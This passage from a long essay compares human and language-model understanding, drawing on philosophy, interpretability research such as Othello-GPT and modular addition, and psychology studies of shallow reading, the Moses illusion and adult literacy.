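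The evidence is clearest for thinking about other minds. A region where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet responds when people read about a character's beliefs, even if nobody asks them about those beliefs. There is less evidence for the other regions, and Casto and colleagues admit that activity in a region doesn't prove that the reader built a model. They also think that shallow understanding may be enough for much of daily life, such as exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist. If so, even the skater might sometimes read the sign without picturing the ice.

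Researchers can examine artificial networks much more closely than brains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews their findings. The best-known case, from 2023, is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own turns the trapped discs to their colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The researchers left every game that began with a particular move, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data, and the model still made legal moves in those games.

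To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, separate small programs that try to read the state of a square from the network's internal activity. Their best probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Simple linear probes did badly at first, which left room for doubt, since a more powerful probe might be doing some of the work itself. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes had been looking for the wrong thing. The network did not sort discs into black and white but into "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe gives each possible state of a square a score,

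$$\text{score}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$$

where **x** is the list of activity values inside the network, **w** is a direction that the probe has learned to associate with that state, and *b* is a constant. The highest score wins. With one such probe for each of the 64 squares, Nanda and colleagues recovered the board almost perfectly.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so both teams also altered the network's internal record of the board. The network then made moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is much stronger evidence than the probe results alone, because it shows that the network used the record to choose its moves.

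Another experiment from 2023 caught a network in the act of replacing memorised answers with a method. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It soon got every training example right and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100 per cent. When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it was treating numbers as angles and adding them by rotation. It scored each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* roughly as

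$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, but with *k* = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers score 0.998 against a maximum of 1. The network therefore combined five values of *k*, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. Nobody had given it this method, but the researchers had penalised large weights, and the switch did not happen without that penalty.

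These were small networks with narrow tasks. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while others compute its last digit, and combining the results gives 95. Also in 2025, Merullo and colleagues removed weights from a language model that mattered only for a few specific inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite text verbatim and answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its logical reasoning.

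Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have three kinds of understanding, because they can connect different descriptions of a thing in one concept, concepts in facts, and facts under a principle. But they also describe models as a "motley mix" of good methods, shortcuts and memorised text, running at once. In one case, researchers found circuitry that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but other circuitry that responded to whether the premises were plausible could override it.

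This evidence shows that a network trained to predict text can contain more than statistics about which words go together. It doesn't show that any particular answer came from an internal model of the relevant facts. A language model might advise against stepping on the ice because it represents how thickness, weight and breaking are related, or because warnings are usually followed by advice to take care. None of these experiments traced how a model processes a sentence about ice, and an Othello board is much simpler than the physical world.

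The account also has to explain why containing a model should be enough for understanding. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, accurately mirrors the planets' movements, but nobody thinks it understands astronomy. A defender can reply that the orrery does not use its model to answer questions or choose what to do. That seems right, but it makes ability part of the account again. The skater meets this account's standard, and so do the islander and the blind man if what they have learned from other people forms an accurate model. The islander might fail if her books had left her thinking that ice bends like rubber.

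### Understanding as contact with the world

Some critics think an internal model is only more symbols unless something connects it to the things it is about. Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem, and Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment illustrates it. On the strictest version of this view, a person understands the word "ice" only through having seen, touched or moved about on ice.

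In a well-known study that Casto and colleagues cite, people who silently read "lick", "pick" or "kick" showed activity in or near the brain areas that control the mouth, arm or leg. This suggests that bodily experience is part of what we understand. But later studies found that such effects depend heavily on the task, and some failed to replicate, so we evidently don't always re-enact a word to understand it.

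The islander is a serious problem for the strict version. John Locke told a story in which a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes freezes so hard that people walk on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replies that he is now sure the ambassador is lying. He had never seen ice, but he plainly understood enough to find the claim incredible. The blind man is in a similar position with "grey". He has never seen any colour, yet he can know what grey ice indicates, that sighted people can recognise it at a glance, and that he should ask one of them.

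It is more plausible to require only some contact to build on, as with people who have only read about bears. The king had such contact, since he knew water, weight and hard ground. Words can sometimes make up for missing contact. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a failure of GPT-3.5, by now an old model. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. When the experimenter made the bag transparent, the model often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many such errors to a poor grasp of what transparency implies, and removed many of them by stating that the person could see the contents. The model's lack of visual experience may explain the mistake, but a sentence often made up for that lack, as it would for the islander.

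Other philosophers think the contact that matters is with people. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Wittgenstein and on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom saying something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. If the skater tells someone that the ice won't hold them and it is a foot thick, they can ask why she said so, blame her and trust her less next time. Fenoglio argues that a language model's output enters this practice only because people take it up, judge it and answer for the consequences. On this view, the model has no standing in the practice, and improving its abilities would not give it any, because standing is a position among other people and not a skill. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

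This version easily includes the islander and the blind man and excludes the model. It openly contradicts the claim that the same performance justifies the same verdict, whoever produces it. But it seems to explain who is responsible for a statement better than who understands it. Courts in many places used to refuse to hear evidence from enslaved people, which took away their standing to testify but did not reduce their understanding of what they had seen and heard. Fenoglio might reply that they kept their standing in the rest of life, and in any case considers it a secondary question whether models understand. Anyone who thinks it is the main question would need a stronger defence of a test that no behaviour could pass.

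### Understanding as a conscious experience

On the remaining account, understanding is an experience. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined two men, one who speaks only French and one who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. Their experiences seem quite different, and he thought the difference includes an experience of understanding. Searle relies on something similar when he reports that the Chinese symbols mean nothing to him. People can test for this kind of understanding only in themselves, by noticing what it is like to read a sentence.

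Conscious understanding and practical understanding can each occur without the other. The skater may read the sign while thinking about dinner, turn back and remember no particular experience of its meaning. People also feel they understand things they can't explain at all. Ryle objected to a related theory, that I understand Plato by reliving his thoughts. The theory requires that nobody can misconstrue their own inner processes, and that similar words always come from similar processes in different people, which nobody could check if the theory were true. He compared drawing conclusions about other people's minds from one's own to examining a single railway signal-box and drawing conclusions about all the rest.

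Ryle added that this inference would be weak for someone who knew nothing about how railway companies standardise their equipment. We do have that kind of knowledge about people. The skater, the islander and the blind man have similar brains and a common ancestry, so we can reasonably suppose that reading is a conscious experience for all three. A language model lacks these similarities, so the same reasoning gives much less support for supposing that it has conscious experience, though this doesn't show that it has none.

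### Where the verdicts split

| Account | Skater | Islander | Blind man ("grey ice") | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes | Yes, with small gaps | Yes, except telling it by sight | Largely, as far as words can show |
| Internal model | Yes | Yes, if her reading gave her the right one | Yes | Depends on what produced the answer |
| Contact, strict version | Yes | Not "ice" | Not "grey" | Not if it has learned only from text |
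| Contact, looser version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Shared way of life | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conscious experience | Yes, when she attends | Yes, when she attends | Yes, when he attends | Unknown |

Only the strict version of the contact account implies that the islander, the blind man and a text-only model all lack understanding. Someone who uses it to show that models don't understand must also say that a well-read blind person doesn't understand colour words. A few philosophers might accept that about the look of a colour, which a blind person does miss. But it is hard to believe that the blind man doesn't understand the sentence as a whole, because he knows exactly what to do about grey ice.

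If understanding is an ability, it is hard to deny that the same performance justifies the same verdict, so the dispute has to be about whether models perform as well as people. On the internal-model account, a good performance is evidence of understanding, but an inspection could overturn it, for a person as much as for a machine. If understanding is a conscious experience, people and models can be treated differently, but then the woman's summary of the newspaper story supports the verdict that she understood it only when combined with what we know about human beings in general.

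Whichever account of meaning we choose, we have to apply it to both people and language models. If the standard is abilities or accurate internal models, people have to meet it too, and only testing people can show how often they do.

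## How much ordinary people understand of what they say and read

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Sarah Constantin described skimming newly published samples of GPT-2's writing. They all looked normal to her. One read like a real science press release, and another like a real fantasy novel. When she read them closely, they made little sense. The press release gave a herd of unicorns a "distinctive horn" and then, in the next sentence, four horns each. In the fantasy sample, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk.

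Constantin found that noticing mistakes in GPT-2's samples depended heavily on her attention. She read one about Spanish history with interest and saw that it was absurd. Her attention drifted during one about video games, which she doesn't care about, and she saw nothing wrong with it. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find any mistakes even when they were looking for them. She concluded that GPT-2 could already pass the Turing test against people "on autopilot". She also agreed with the economist Robin Hanson that people produce a lot of their speech by combining words that usually go together. Hanson had found that most of his students gave the wrong answer whenever an exam question required more than that.

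Her observation about reading is easy to believe. A reader who doesn't notice that a unicorn is described as having both one horn and four can hardly have pictured it. Her inference about speech is weaker, because people overlook contradictions much more easily than they write them. A commenter on her blog pointed out that GPT-2 contradicted itself in a way that human writers rarely do, even online.

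Constantin also wrote that she couldn't tell from casual conversation which job applicants could solve a simple maths problem. Several commenters were astonished, since they thought they could easily tell. Constantin replied that perhaps they asked probing questions, whereas she kept to subjects everyone knows about, such as family. If she was right, small talk reveals little about what a person can work out. This is one person's experience, but psychologists have studied such lapses in controlled experiments since long before GPT-2.

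### Moses and the Ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though most of them know that in the Bible it was Noah who took the animals. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson put four such questions to volunteers, after warning them that some might be impossible to answer. The volunteers gave the tempting answer 52 per cent of the time, although they knew enough to spot the mistake.

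People who answer a question containing a wrong name or word may have noticed the error but been too polite to say so. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this by offering "can't say" as a possible answer to every question. Each volunteer got forty questions, twenty of which contained such an error. In another experiment, the researchers also paid volunteers for right answers and fined them for wrong ones.

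| Experiment | Tempting answers to faulty questions |
|---|---|
| Erickson and Mattson, questions without a list of answers | 52% |
| Speckmann and Unkelbach, 98 students, "can't say" on the list | 49% |
| The same with 200 Americans online and a clearer label than "can't say" | 53% |
| 315 students in three groups: no money at stake | 48% |
| 15 cents won or lost per question | 45% |
| 30 cents won or lost per question | 40% |

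Ignorance explains very little of this. The researchers afterwards checked whether the 200 Americans knew the relevant facts, such as who had taken the animals on the Ark. When they left out every question for which a person lacked that knowledge, the rate of tempting answers fell only from 54 to 52 per cent.

People do pay some attention to the name. Hardly anyone falls for the question if Nixon takes the animals instead of Moses. The most popular explanation is that people check only whether the parts of a question roughly fit what they remember, and Moses fits well enough because he, like Noah, is a bearded leader from the Old Testament.

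*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner 2002), which lists two decades of such studies, includes a related experiment by Barton and Sanford that shows how rough this check can be. Volunteers read a short passage about an accident and were asked where the survivors should be buried. Only 60 per cent objected that survivors are alive. When the question was about burying the injured, 17.5 per cent objected, and when it was about "the surviving dead", 23 per cent did. In a further test, between 73 and 93 per cent noticed the problem if the accident was a bicycle crash, but only 26 to 46 per cent did if it was a plane crash. People missed the problem more often with a plane crash because burial fits their idea of one.

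People who answer "two" seem to be relying on loose associations, as Mitchell suspected models did with the sports car and the mail truck. They understand most of the question, since they know what an ark is and what is being counted, but they haven't taken in all of it.

### Sentences read just well enough

People also misread plain sentences about strangers, so general knowledge doesn't seem to explain all these errors. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, studied sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Most readers first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted, then have to start again when they reach "ran", which needs a subject. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads the reader the wrong way at first.

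Christianson and colleagues tested readers' understanding with yes/no questions. Readers knew that the deer had run, but they often also said that the man had hunted the deer, which the sentence doesn't state. That could be a sensible guess, since a man hunting in a wood with deer may well be hunting them. A similar guess makes no sense for "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", because "Anna dressed" on its own means that she dressed herself. Readers still tended to believe both that the baby played and that Anna dressed it. Christianson and colleagues concluded that people settle for an interpretation that is "good enough" to satisfy them. Researchers had previously assumed that readers either correct an initial misreading completely or fail to make sense of the sentence.

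People also misunderstand less awkward sentences. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira, who also worked on the garden-path study, gave people short passives such as "The dog was bitten by the man." According to *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?*, they reversed the roles on about a quarter of trials when the event was implausible, apparently because they relied on what usually happens between dogs and men. Reading a sentence quickly doesn't mean understanding it, either. In *Effects of individual differences in text exposure on sentence comprehension*, people read passives faster than any other type of sentence except simple actives, but understood them worst of the four types tested.

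Defenders of the theory point out that full analysis takes effort and is often unnecessary. *Good enough processing*, a review of twenty years of this research, emphasises the task, since people usually analyse a sentence only as far as they need to respond in time. Critics reply that "good enough" means little until someone specifies what the analysis has to be good enough for. *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage* gives the example "Some girl pushed every boy", which can mean that one girl pushed them all or that a different girl may have pushed each boy. A reader who never settles on one meaning has understood enough to know that every boy was pushed, but not enough to know whether the same girl pushed them all.

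This criticism seems right, and it applies equally to the claim that everyday language use shows understanding. Most everyday exchanges require little understanding. If people analyse sentences only as far as an exchange requires, a smooth exchange shows only that they understood at least that much.

### When a believable conclusion passes for a valid one

If understanding is an ability, someone who understands a few sentences should be able to tell what follows from them. People are often bad at this when logic and common sense disagree. For example, many people say that if all students read and some readers write essays, it follows that some students write essays. They are much less likely to say that if all students read and some readers are professors, it follows that some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid, because the readers who write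 essays or are professors needn't include any students.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave problems like these to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. For a later version, they recruited 625 British volunteers online in 2023, and each did one problem of each of three types. The researchers wrote all the problems themselves so that the models couldn't have seen them in training.

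People and models both did well on the easiest type. When told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, they could conclude that seas are smaller than puddles, and the absurdity of the premise made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Arguments like the one about students were harder. People and all five models were more accurate on these when the believable answer was also the logical one, and both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

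The hardest type was the Wason selection task, which Peter Wason published in 1968. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people choose D and 3. They do far better when the cards show a beer, a soda and two ages, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

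Lampinen and colleagues made everyone pick exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The researchers then recruited 360 more volunteers and offered them a 50p bonus for a right answer, which made no significant difference. The models were generally more accurate than the people. In an earlier study that the paper cites, even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

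The human results still matter, even though these models are now obsolete. Critics had cited similar lapses as a reason to doubt that language models really reason, but if being swayed by content disqualifies a model, it disqualifies most people too. One could conclude that neither reasons, but then it is hard to explain why both did so well with the puddles. The similarity doesn't prove that people and models reason in the same way. They made different mistakes on the card task, and Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether the models copied human errors from their training text or learned that believable conclusions are usually true.

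### Thinking that you know how a zip works

People also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked graduate students at Yale to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood a long list of devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped, and dropped further after a question that depended on knowing the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it in undergraduates as well.

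The drop in self-rated understanding was much smaller, or absent, when people had to recall the capitals of countries, retell the plot of a film or explain how to do something, such as bake cookies, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that having a device in front of us makes us think we could explain its workings from memory. We also rarely have to explain how something like a zip works, so we seldom find out that we can't.

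Somebody who can't explain how a zip works still knows what "zip" means. They can ask for one, complain that it is stuck and tell it from a button. So the experiment doesn't show that people misunderstand everyday words, but it does show that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to what a person could explain. This is a problem for the view that people understand, and machines do not, because people have an inner experience of understanding. The students presumably had that experience when they gave themselves the higher ratings.

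### Passing the test without grasping the subject

In 1973, Stanley Erlwanger, a researcher in mathematics education, published a study of a twelve-year-old American boy he called Benny. Benny's school used a course in which pupils worked through booklets by themselves and moved on when they scored 80 per cent or more on a test. He had made good progress for years, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics.

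Erlwanger asked Benny how he got his answers. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point. 5/10 and 4/11 both became 1.5, and he saw nothing odd in 11/4 also being 1.5. He added 0.3 and 0.4 and got 0.07, because each number had one digit after the point and he thought the answer should have two. That rule gives the right result in multiplication, so it had worked for him in some tests. When his answer didn't match the answer key, he tried others until one did. He called this search for the key's answers a "wild goose chase" and concluded that mathematics was a set of arbitrary rules that somebody had made up.

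Erlwanger's study of Benny doesn't show how many other pupils were like him. Physics teachers have better figures. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of 29 questions in everyday language that require no calculation. The wrong options are common beliefs. One question concerns a head-on collision between a heavy truck and a small car. Under Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other, but many students who can recite the law answer that the truck exerts more.

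The physicist Richard Hake collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students in 1998. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class had made, using its average percentage scores before and after the course:

$$g=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{100-\text{before}}$$

The courses that relied on traditional lectures had an average *g* of 0.23. A class that started at 45 per cent would finish at about 58, just short of the 60 per cent at which, according to the test's designers, a student begins to think in Newton's terms. Courses in which students regularly discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48, about twice as much.

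Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, found that his students were better at a standard calculation about electric circuits than at predicting what a circuit would do. He put both kinds of problem in the same exam. Students averaged about 7 marks out of 10 on the calculation, and about 5 on a problem that asked what would happen to some light bulbs when someone closed a switch, which takes hardly any calculation. When Mazur gave his class a test of basic ideas about force, one student asked whether to answer the way he had taught them or the way she really thought about these things.

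Benny and the physics students get right answers by a method that fails when the question changes, which is what critics suspect language models of doing. Their teachers discovered this by asking a different kind of question, much as Turing's examiner does in the viva.

A good research paper used to be fairly safe evidence that its authors understood it. The committee for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in its field, no longer relies on that. The committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. The committee also expected many more submissions, and STOC eventually listed 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

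STOC requires every paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains it on camera. *Author Video Instructions* allows AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. This is a weaker check than an oral exam, because an author can rehearse a script and nobody interrupts with questions. But the rule makes sense only if a correct proof is no longer enough to show that its named author understands it. The rule is not evidence for or against the AI understanding the proof.

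### How well adults read

Psychology experiments mostly use students and online volunteers. The best source on the wider population is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, carries out about once a decade. In the latest round, in 2023, about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies did reading, number and problem-solving tasks.

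The OECD's survey of adult skills scores literacy from 0 to 500 and divides the scale into levels. According to its *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and find clearly marked information, and those below it can at best understand short, simple sentences. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that, on average across the OECD countries, 26 per cent of adults were at or below Level 1. Only 12 per cent reached Level 4 or 5, where people can deal with long, dense texts on several pages and weigh subtle claims against the evidence. The average score was 260, in Level 2. Finland averaged 296, the United States 258 and Chile 218.

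Education makes a large difference to how well adults read, but it doesn't guarantee that they read well. The OECD reports that 61 per cent of adults who didn't finish upper secondary school were below Level 2, which means they struggle with long texts that contain some distracting information. Among adults with a university degree or similar qualification, 13 per cent were also below Level 2.

The survey figures show that the average reader is a good deal weaker than people with university jobs tend to imagine, and it is usually people with university jobs who write about machine understanding. The figures don't show that a quarter of adults fail to understand what people say to them, because the survey tests reading, and a person who reads badly may follow a conversation well. Some of the low scorers are immigrants who would have done better in their own language, and the averages include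 people who got only a brief interview because they didn't speak the language of the test.

The OECD also compared AI with adults on an earlier version of these tests in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). It asked a small group of computer scientists which questions the AI of 2021 could answer. They estimated that it could answer roughly 80 per cent of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions. These were expert opinions, not test results, and they date from before ChatGPT. Even then, the experts thought AI would outscore most adults in reading, although such a score may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

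### Do people recover when they think again?

An obvious objection to much of this evidence is that people weren't trying. They know about Noah, and they will correct themselves if someone points out the wrong name. On this view, the experiments show lapses of attention and are not evidence of what people can understand.

In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested how well people correct their own mistakes. They gave 100 Americans twenty questions, half of them faulty. People first had five seconds to answer each question while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little chance to think. Then they saw the question again, with no pattern to remember and no time limit.

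On the faulty questions, participants were right 20 per cent of the time at first and 36 per cent of the time after reflection. They corrected only about one in five of their initial mistakes. They scored 89 and then 92 per cent on the normal questions, so they generally knew the material. A separate group that answered only once, without any time limit, did no better, which suggests that participants weren't just sticking to their first answer for the sake of consistency.

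One result supports the reply. Even in a hurry, people who fell for a faulty question were less confident than those who correctly answered a normal one. Beucler and colleagues infer that people partly register the mistake straight away, so those who missed it may have vaguely sensed that something was wrong without acting on it.

Other ways of making people think harder also help a little. The top reward in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment, up to 12 euros in total, cut the tempting answers by about a sixth. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found that people caught more errors when the print was hard to read. They also got fewer of the normal questions right, so the effect was partly due to people trusting their first thought less, whether it was good or bad. In Lampinen and colleagues' card task, the slowest 15 per cent of people, who took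 more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. But they may simply be better at such puzzles.

So the reply is right that people have the knowledge, but wrong if it means that they will usually apply it once they have time. Most need someone to tell them where to look. Whether or not this failure should count against a person's ability, the same standard should apply to a model that gets a question right only after a hint.

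The reply doesn't account for Benny, who was paying attention. The more carefully he applied his rules, the more reliably he got 1.5. It also doesn't account for a student who sincerely believes that the truck pushes harder than the car. Reflection can't correct either of them, because it can only bring back what a person already knows.

### What everyday talk is evidence of

Researchers design faulty questions to catch people out, and life contains few of them. Someone who only checks for a rough fit will therefore get by nearly all the time. This is reassuring about people, but it also limits what we can learn from their success. Suppose, just for illustration, that careful readers and rough readers both answer 90 per cent of normal questions correctly, while careful readers catch 90 per cent of faulty ones and rough readers 20 per cent. The odds that someone is a careful reader change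 with each right answer as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{careful})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{rough})}$$

For a normal question the fraction is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so a right answer leaves the odds unchanged. For a faulty question it is 0.9/0.2, so a right answer multiplies the odds by 4.5. We can therefore learn more about how closely someone listens from one faulty question than from a hundred exchanges about the weather.

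But a rough reader still understands a great deal. Only someone who had heard of the Ark would answer "two". In everyday life, people also ask each other what they meant, retell stories, and turn up at the right restaurant on the right day. Someone who misunderstood most of what they heard could not keep this up for long. Ordinary talk over weeks and years is therefore very good evidence that people understand the familiar matters they talk about well enough for their purposes.

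A person's summary of a story is weak evidence that they took in every word of a given sentence, and even weaker evidence that they could explain the subject. The woman who summed up the story about the bridge showed that she knew what happened and why the repairs are late. She may have missed that the story gave two different dates for the bankruptcy, and she may not know how bankruptcy works. We would normally still say that she understood the story.

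## When a mistake counts against the ability: competence and performance

If the woman who summed up the story about the bridge missed the conflicting dates, most people would blame haste rather than conclude that she can't compare two dates. When a language model makes the same mistake, people are much quicker to draw that conclusion. Linguists and psychologists have a distinction that helps decide whether this is fair. In 1965, Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion.

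A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people also get lost in "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked", though they easily follow "The dog that the cat scratched barked", because they know the grammar but run out of memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

Performance can also be better than competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, contrast a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails because of nerves. Psychologists look out for both when they test people, but researchers who test language models worry almost entirely about the first. That worry is reasonable, since a model may have seen the questions in training, but researchers who never consider that a model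 might fail despite having an ability will treat every failure as a sign that the ability is missing.

To avoid assuming that models know things, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. Whether a system is competent then depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal.

### Infants, a chimpanzee and some image classifiers

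Psychologists who study infants and animals faced this problem first, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who test machines should learn from them. Infants drop their favourite toys as if they don't expect them to fall. They may just have poor control of their hands, so researchers showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, so they apparently knew something about gravity that their poor hand control had hidden.

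Removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal an ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. To get around this obstacle, researchers placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. His failure is stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

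Firestone wanted the same care taken with neural networks that classify images, which made some strange mistakes. Changing a photograph in ways too small for people to see could make a network call a cat a dog. Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that fooled networks even when a simulated human retina had filtered the picture. These changes looked doglike to people as well, and people who saw the picture only briefly tended to say "dog". Networks also labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone gave people such a list to choose from, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

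Other mistakes remained after this kind of check. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone ruled out blurry eyesight, an unfair list of answers and pictures tailored to people as explanations, and concluded that these networks really did lack something. The networks were not language models and are long out of date, but the procedure still makes sense. A tester looks for a superficial cause of the failure, removes it, and takes the failure more seriously if it persists.

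### Two forms of anthropocentric bias

Anthropocentric bias means holding machines to human standards without a reason. It is the opposite of anthropomorphic bias, which means crediting machines with human qualities without enough evidence. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's successful method because people don't use it.

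Auxiliary oversight means ignoring auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure other than lacking the tested ability. One such factor is an additional skill that the test requires. For instance, a model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", yet do badly when a prompt asks which sentence is better. Millière and Rathkopf think the probabilities are the fairer test of grammar, since judging sentences is a separate skill. But auxiliary factors can affect probabilities too, as Pasternak found with stressed words.

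Another auxiliary factor is the amount of computation a model can do before it answers. A model cannot solve many multi-step problems if it has to answer at once, much as a student may fail at mental arithmetic but succeed with pen and paper. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. They gave it a sentence with a blank, in which someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. Only the amount of processing had changed, so the early mistake was poor evidence that the model couldn't work out the answer.

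The remaining factor is interference between mechanisms. The network that learned to add by rotating angles still got new sums wrong for a while after it had formed that method, because its memorised answers interfered. People who know about Noah and still answer "two" may have a similar problem. This excuse is the hardest to assess because the interfering mechanism is part of the network, unlike a student's nerves, which can pass. If it always interferes, there is little point in crediting the network with the ability, unless researchers can switch off the interference and show that the good method then works.

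Claude 3.5 adds numbers using separate pathways for the rough sum and the last digit, which is not the method schools teach. Concluding from this alone that the model can't add would be mechanistic chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general and flexible enough for new cases. A memorised table of sums fails that test because it is useless for any sum that isn't in it.

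Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thinking may be the only standard we have, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. They reply that we can, and probably must, start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. Researchers may then find that models have abilities that don't match any of ours. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against defining an ability in terms of the human brain. If reasoning is defined as something only neurons can do, no experiment could show that a computer reasons.

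This is a good answer for abilities such as adding or following grammar, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that understanding is a conscious experience. That person can propose, as an empirical hypothesis and not a definition, that consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Searle's view of the brain's causal powers was such a hypothesis, though he had little evidence for it.

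### Practice for people and none for the models

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the nouns in between. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled such nested sentences better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.

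In 2023, Lampinen tested models again with a few examples in the prompt, which was still less help than the people had received. The models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the human test. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

A few examples can show a model what the task is but can hardly teach it English grammar, so the models had presumably learned the grammar already and the original test had not revealed it. Their success on more deeply nested sentences supports this, since they could not simply copy the pattern from shallower examples. We can't say that the models beat people on the deepest sentences, because nobody tested people on them.

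### An alphabet in the wrong order

A dispute about analogies shows that it can be hard to agree on what counts as an auxiliary factor. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students on most puzzles of this type. They concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy.

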